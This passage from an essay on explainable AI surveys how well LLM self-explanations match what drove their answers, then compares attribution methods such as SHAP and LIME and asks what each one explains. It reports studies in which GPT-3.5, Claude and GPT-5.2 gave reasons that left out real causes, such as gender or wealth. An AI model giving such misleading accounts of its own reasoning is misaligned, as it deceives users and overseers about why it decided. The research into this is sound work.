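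Language models can also give reasons for their answers, and concept effects can be used to check those reasons. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills 85% of the time and their age 62% of the time, but never their gender. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and left the rest of the question unchanged, GPT-3.5 preferred the other candidate, again the woman, 70% of the time.

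They measure a concept's effect by how far the distribution of answers moves:

effect = Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) / p(y)],

where p(y) and p′(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the change. For the swap this is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If the answers hadn't shifted, it would be 0. When a concept has several possible alternative values, they average the effect over them. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations present them as influential.

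GPT-4o listed the concepts and rewrote the questions. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of 60 questions, 30 about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. They used a statistical model to pool information across questions.

| Model | Stereotypes | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

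The ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. On the stereotypes, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man checks an oven and a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious, but their explanations left it out. In a medical case, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of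 0.07.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer ones and reached a more favourable conclusion, though they asked a different question: does an explanation help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case? They turned rows from seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease and income, into short descriptions and formed 7,000 pairs that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

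(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 80% to 86% would score 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues attribute this partly to self-knowledge.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained this by citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Mayne's group collected only one answer per case, so chance may account for some of the misleading explanations, but it is unlikely to account for the average gain over thousands of pairs.

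The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can omit one cause and still help predict the next answer. Mayne and colleagues criticise the earlier method for changing one concept at a time, which misses interactions. They also report that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. Their own pairs of cases are more realistic, but when two features differ, a correct prediction doesn't show which one changed the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations help people and language models predict answers, and that how much they help depends on how researchers construct the second case.

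*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests a model's account of itself in another way, by asking the model for an edit that would reverse its answer and then trying the edit. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to give reasons that match what affected their decisions. It inserts a factor into a question and rewards the model for mentioning the factor if and only if it changed the decision. Success would make the explanations more accurate about the model, but would not improve the model's knowledge of the world. For example, a model's explanation might correctly state that it prefers women as nurses, but the model would know no more about nursing than before.

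### Attributions built into the model

The company Guide Labs proposes to stop explaining language models after the fact. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that post-hoc methods rely on structure that ordinary training never created. For instance, SHAP's reference values may create inputs the model has never seen, as deleting words does. Ordinary training also doesn't tie a model's written reasoning to the computation behind its answer. They add that equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions, as the models of income and rent did.

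Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which some words are masked, so masked words are a normal part of its input. To measure a word's influence, a user masks it and records how the score of the output changes. Another layer makes that score an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, and a separately reported remainder. Users can also retrieve training texts that the model represents similarly, but Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't show that a text influenced the output. By their own figures, the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which other developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

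Masking deals with the unnatural inputs, but it also implicitly settles the choice between marginal and conditional values. A model that has learned to handle missing words will infer a masked word from the others, so the attribution behaves like a conditional one. If a review calls the waiter "rude and unfriendly", masking either adjective may hardly change the prediction, and both will seem unimportant. An auditor who wants to know how the model uses a particular word may need to replace it with a different word.

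Madsen and colleagues themselves describe a limit of the concept layer. A variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The variable's contribution to the score would still be exact, but a reader who trusted the label would misinterpret it. The layer also has to be in place during training, so a lender that rents a closed model can't add it. To find out whether an applicant's job affected the decision, the lender would still have to rewrite her letter and submit each version many times.

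## Do published methods say what they explain?

A lender who rewrites an applicant's letter to see how a language model's answer changes knows that she is studying the model. But a reader who sees "income: 0.06" in a published analysis may not know whether the number describes a model, borrowers in general, or what would happen if a borrower earned more. Some of the papers that introduced the methods are clearer about this than others.

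### What the inventors set out to explain

The LIME paper's title ends with "Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", so its target is a model. But LIME is meant to do more than describe the model. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, quote the tasks on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested it, which include deciding whether to trust a prediction and choosing between models. Whether a prediction deserves trust depends on how likely it is to be right, which depends on the world. To recognise "Posting" as a bad reason for the newsgroup classifier's output, a user would already need to know something about atheism and newsgroups.

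Lundberg and Lee also wanted to explain why a model makes a particular prediction. Their definition gives conditional values, but their software computes marginal ones, so a "SHAP value" for rent in the lender example could be 0.4 or 0, depending on which an author means.

Friedman offered partial dependence plots as a way to interpret a fitted function. He added that the plots are informative about the real relationship to the extent that the fitted function resembles the true one. Zhao and Hastie later worked out when that relationship is causal.

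Permutation importance started as a way to find out which features a random forest's accuracy depends on. Fisher and colleagues named their version "model reliance", which identifies the model as the thing being explained. But the measure also depends on the world, because its loss compares predictions with actual outcomes.

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation only in terms of the model's score. But according to Buchholz, they want such explanations to inform people, give them grounds to contest a decision, and show them "what could be changed to receive a desired result in the future". The model alone is enough to inform people, and it provides part of what they need to contest a decision. Showing them what to change also requires knowing what their actions would cause, which is why the applicant needed a smaller raise than her counterfactual suggested.

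In the table, "causal for the output" means that the analyst changes entries in the model's input and records the model's output. None of these quantities is, by itself, a causal effect on the outcome.

| Method | What its inventors want to explain | Quantity computed | Model or world | Associational or causal | Is the target stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A classifier's predictions, so that users can decide whether to trust them | Weights of a linear formula fitted around one input | Model | Causal for the output | Explicit: the title names predictions, though trust also depends on the world |
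| SHAP | Why a model makes a certain prediction | Each feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the average | Marginal: model. Conditional: model and data together | Marginal: causal for the output. Conditional: associational | Ambiguous: the definition and the software differ |
| Partial dependence | The fitted function and, if it is close to the truth, the real relationship | Average output with one feature overwritten | Model; the world only under further conditions | Causal for the output | Explicit about model and world, but the causal condition came later |
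| Permutation importance | Which features a model's accuracy depends on | Rise in the loss when one feature is shuffled | The model's fit to the world | Causal for the loss | Implicit in the original, explicit in "model reliance" |
| Counterfactual explanations | Why a decision came out as it did, and what to change | Nearest input with a different output | Model | Causal for the output | Ambiguous: the definition names the model, but the advice concerns a person's life |

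The inventors mostly name the model as their target. The ambiguity comes from the purposes they add and from quantities that share a name.

In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examine method papers for other hidden assumptions. They ask whether each paper treats explanations as existing independently of the people who receive them, and how anyone could come to know them. They class plain gradients as logical positivist and Integrated Gradients as postmodern. They set aside the real-world objects that the data might represent, so a method can be classified in their scheme without its users knowing whether it explains a classifier or a disease.

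### Alice's spam filter

Renftle and colleagues approach the problem through the questions a user might ask. Alice's spam filter marks an e-mail as spam, and she is curious. Renftle and colleagues list seven questions she could reasonably have, and three of them sound almost the same:

- How does the filter distinguish spam from other e-mail?
- What distinguishes the e-mails labelled as spam in the training data from the rest?
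- What distinguishes spam from normal e-mail in general?

The first is about the model, the second about a data set and the third about the world. The third may not have an answer. If people disagree about which e-mails are spam, no universal rule exists, and a more accurate filter won't help Alice find one.

Renftle and colleagues report a consensus in the literature that explanation algorithms primarily explain models, not the real world. They conclude that existing algorithms address only the question of how to explain a model, which they rephrase as how to represent it by a simple function of features that people understand. An algorithm may also help explain the real world as a side effect, if someone derives simple functions from several good filters and compares them. But training simple models directly on readable features would serve the same purpose.

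Their conclusion about models seems too narrow. They rule out "Why did the filter mark this e-mail as spam?" because the answer requires knowing how the filter came about. Yet earlier they accept that a counterfactual could answer it by showing which few words would have to change for the e-mail to pass. A partial dependence curve isn't a simplified copy of the filter either. Still, the first question does differ from the other two, and users don't always ask the first.

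Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could choose several goals. Twenty (58.8%) wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug a model, and only 3 wanted to comply with regulations. Some may have taken "patterns in data" to mean the patterns a model had picked up. Even so, many seem to have used these methods to answer something like Alice's second question, when the consensus Renftle describes is that the methods answer the first.

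### Forty methods for 34 people

The 34 respondents named 40 different methods in 6 classes. Feature attribution was the most popular class, with 24 respondents using 16 techniques between them. When asked why they had chosen their method, 18 respondents cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research.

Eight respondents either hadn't evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, but that comparison can't show whether an explanation describes the model or the world. Suppose a doctor objects to an explanation that links asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The explanation may be unfaithful, the model may have learned something false, or the association may be real and due to better care, as it was in the pneumonia project.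 If the doctor agrees with an explanation, it may only match what she expected.

About three quarters of participants said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The sample is also too small for precise percentages.

The survey took papers from three large machine-learning conferences and filtered the abstracts by keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then selected the papers that claimed to study explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 it selected.

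| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Shows a concrete use, such as debugging | 76% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| Includes a study with users | 11% |
| Defines interpretability or explainability formally | 11% |

These figures describe what papers claim, and Moshkovitz and colleagues don't treat them as a judgment of quality. They checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. Errors matter most for the rare answers, because if Gemini were wrong one time in eight, an answer could reach a share of 11% through mistakes alone.

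The survey also covers much more than model-agnostic methods. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about explaining black boxes after training, and 18% concerned feature attribution or saliency maps. A paper without a formal definition of explainability may still define its own quantity exactly, as Lundberg and Lee did, but an exact formula doesn't settle whether its result is about borrowers. So the 11% is evidence that the field rarely formalises its aims, but it doesn't measure how many papers leave their target unclear.

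### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI systems have similar problems and should be treated as statistical estimates. Its demonstrations use networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on a network's internal activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer of the trained language model BERT gave better results than guessing, but each layer's results were statistically indistinguishable from those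 of the same layer in 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's initial word vectors, and about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and clearly better towards the end, so the model had learned something about geography. But anyone who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its layers with a lot of information that was already in the word vectors.

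The test behind these comparisons works for other methods as well. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks, count how many score at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

Probes need access to a network's internals, so these experiments don't test LIME or SHAP. Even a random network responds more strongly to some inputs than to others, and a LIME explanation of it can be perfectly faithful. The explanation becomes a false discovery when someone presents it as something the network learned about film reviews. So whether a random network exposes an error depends on what the explanation was meant to describe.

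*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The estimate may be noisy, even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. An example of the fourth is when researchers can read a concept off a network's activations and conclude that the network uses it. Reading a marginal Shapley value as a fact about borrowers is the same kind of mismatch.

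To prevent this, researchers should specify which questions about the system the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error over the questions. For LIME, the questions are what the model returns for altered inputs, the explanations are linear formulas with at most K features, and the errors are squared. In the first coin game, the equal-weights formula was off by 5 at every input, so the smallest average squared error was 25. Reporting that number would warn readers that no linear formula describes the game well. If several explanations do equally well, such as turning over either coin to get below 15, researchers should report all of them.

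Some would object that the framework requires more than a description needs. Bordt and colleagues, whose view the paper discusses, regard explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, much as an average describes a list of numbers. That seems right for an exact partial dependence curve of one model. But a claim about the data-generating process is an inference from limited data, so it is hard to justify without error bars and alternatives. The framework covers only the system and its inputs, so someone who wants to explain a disease also has to argue that the system represents the disease correctly.

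### How readers take an attribution

Sarpong and Commey list three statements that, they report, have all appeared in published applied papers:

1. The feature caused the prediction.
2. Increasing the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution.
3. The feature is more important than another one for the underlying phenomenon.

They object that none of these statements follows from a standard attribution without strong assumptions about the data-generating process. The objection fits the third statement, which is about the world, but the first two are about the model, and queries can test them. A nonzero marginal Shapley value gives some support to the first, because a feature that never affects the output always gets a value of zero.

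The second statement is usually false, even for a simple model. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £3,000 more than average. Her marginal Shapley value for income is 6, but another £1,000 would add only 2 points. A reader who accepts the second statement has misunderstood the formula, while one who accepts the third is drawing a conclusion about the world instead of the model. Warning either reader that correlation isn't causation wouldn't help much.

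Sarpong and Commey don't cite the papers that contain these statements, so we can't tell how common they are. The other evidence is also indirect. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations while misunderstanding and misusing them. The researchers in the cancer study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticised read Shapley values as causal effects, and Michiels and colleagues, experts on Shapley values, came close to doing the same with obesity. If specialists so easily read Shapley values causally, other readers probably do too, though these cases don't show how often.

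### Reporting checklists

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items. Three specify the question: the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the reference data. Four specify the method, including how it fills in absent features, which mathematical properties it has, and how precise the calculation is. The other three concern evidence, such as a measure of faithfulness and any known problems that apply.

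One of their worked examples is a model that predicts default from 14 features. The report states that the attributions are marginal Shapley values, calculated exactly with TreeSHAP and 1,000 reference records, and that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Another analyst could repeat the calculation from this information. The entry "no sampling error" is a little overstated, since a different 1,000 records would give slightly different values.

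A reader of this example still wouldn't know whether she can conclude anything about borrowers. No checklist item covers that directly. The last item comes closest because its list of known problems includes causal misinterpretation, but the example mentions only the correlated features. The checklist would need another item stating what the result is meant to describe and whether the claim is associational or causal.

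In a shorter checklist, Moshkovitz and colleagues say a research paper should have a precisely defined aim, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They praise counterfactual explanations for having a well-defined objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters a prediction. I agree that the definition is precise, but it doesn't clear up the ambiguity about advice.

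The second requirement is the most useful for identifying a target, because different evidence would refute different claims. If "income matters" means that the lender's score rises when someone raises the income entry by £1,000, a single query could refute it. If it means that people with higher incomes repay more often, we need repayment records to test it. If it means that a raise would make people repay more often, we need an experiment or well-supported causal assumptions. Authors who can't say which kind of evidence would prove them wrong probably haven't decided what they are explaining.

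Some researchers would rather keep inventing explanation methods and let the theory follow, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress before the theory came, because predictions visibly improved. I find this convincing because developers of a new explanation method often can't say what it would mean for it to be better than the old one.

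### Start from the purpose?

Buchholz argues that analysts should first state their goal, then work out what has to be explained to whom in order to reach it, and only then choose a method. By this standard, he judges counterfactual explanations suitable for contesting a decision but not for advising people how to reverse it. He also complained in 2022 that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act specified the precise purpose of its transparency requirements. The EU Court of Justice has since named a purpose for the GDPR's requirements, which is to let people exercise their right to contest an automated decision.

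The proposal is sensible, but Buchholz considers only explanations of things within machine learning, namely a prediction, the relation between inputs and outputs, or a system's internal state. None of these suits a medical researcher who wants to understand a disease. The scheme works for her if the topic can also be the phenomenon itself, in this case the disease. The answer may then be that no explanation of a model is enough and she needs a trial.

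The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). As Buchholz summarises her view, notions such as interpretability lack precise definitions and obscure the real goals, such as safety or non-discrimination. Interpretability is a means to these goals, and once we name them, we may find other ways to reach them.

The blood pressure example supports her, because an auditor looking for discrimination could have compared the predictions for old and young patients directly, without using the misleading Shapley value for age. Similarly, Renftle and colleagues point out that people may trust a system because of its past performance or its developers' reputation.

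Krishnan's argument is weaker when understanding is the goal. Laura wanted to know how language and maths skills are related, and she could not have learned that from a safety test. Naming the goal still helps, because she could have met hers by averaging the recorded grades, without training a network.

### One method, several targets

A defender of the existing methods can reply that they don't need a single target. Buchholz notes that the same means can serve different ends, and Watson's distinction between questions about a model and questions about a system leaves room for both. Suppose the partial dependence curve of a lender's model rises from 5% to 12% as applicants' debts grow. The analyst could make at least three claims with it:

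- *About the model:* overwriting the debt entry in all the records raises the average predicted risk from 5% to 12%. This needs only the model and the records.
- *About an association:* among people who are alike in the other recorded features, those with more debt default more often on average. This also requires the model to be close to the best possible predictor, including for the combinations of features that the curve uses.
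- *About a cause:* if people took on more debt, more of them would default. This requires, in addition, that the other features meet the back-door criterion.

All three may be legitimate uses of the same curve, so the reply succeeds against anyone who wants a method to have one fixed meaning. But the user has to say which claim she is making and defend the assumptions it needs, and she should do both before she sees the result. Otherwise she could present a striking curve as a discovery about debt and, when questioned, fall back on saying that it only described the model.

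A statement of the target can be short. Here is one for an attribution analysis like Sarpong and Commey's example, with invented results:

A lender's model predicted a 21% risk of default for one applicant, compared with its average prediction of 8%. To explain the model's prediction to the applicant and to auditors, analysts calculated marginal Shapley values for version 3 of the model, which uses 14 features. The calculation fills in absent features from 1,000 randomly chosen past applications, regardless of the applicant's other entries, and the attributions add up to the difference of 13 percentage points. Income has the largest attribution, 6 points, which is how much entering her income raises the predicted risk, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be entered. With a second set of 1,000 applications, no attribution changed by more than 0.3 points. The 6 points are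 not the effect of a small raise. When the analysts added £1,000 to the income entry and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell by 0.2 points. Because income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, some of the records in the calculation combine values that rarely occur together. The analysis does not show that people with low incomes default more often, which would require repayment records, or that earning more would make this applicant more likely to repay, which would require causal evidence.
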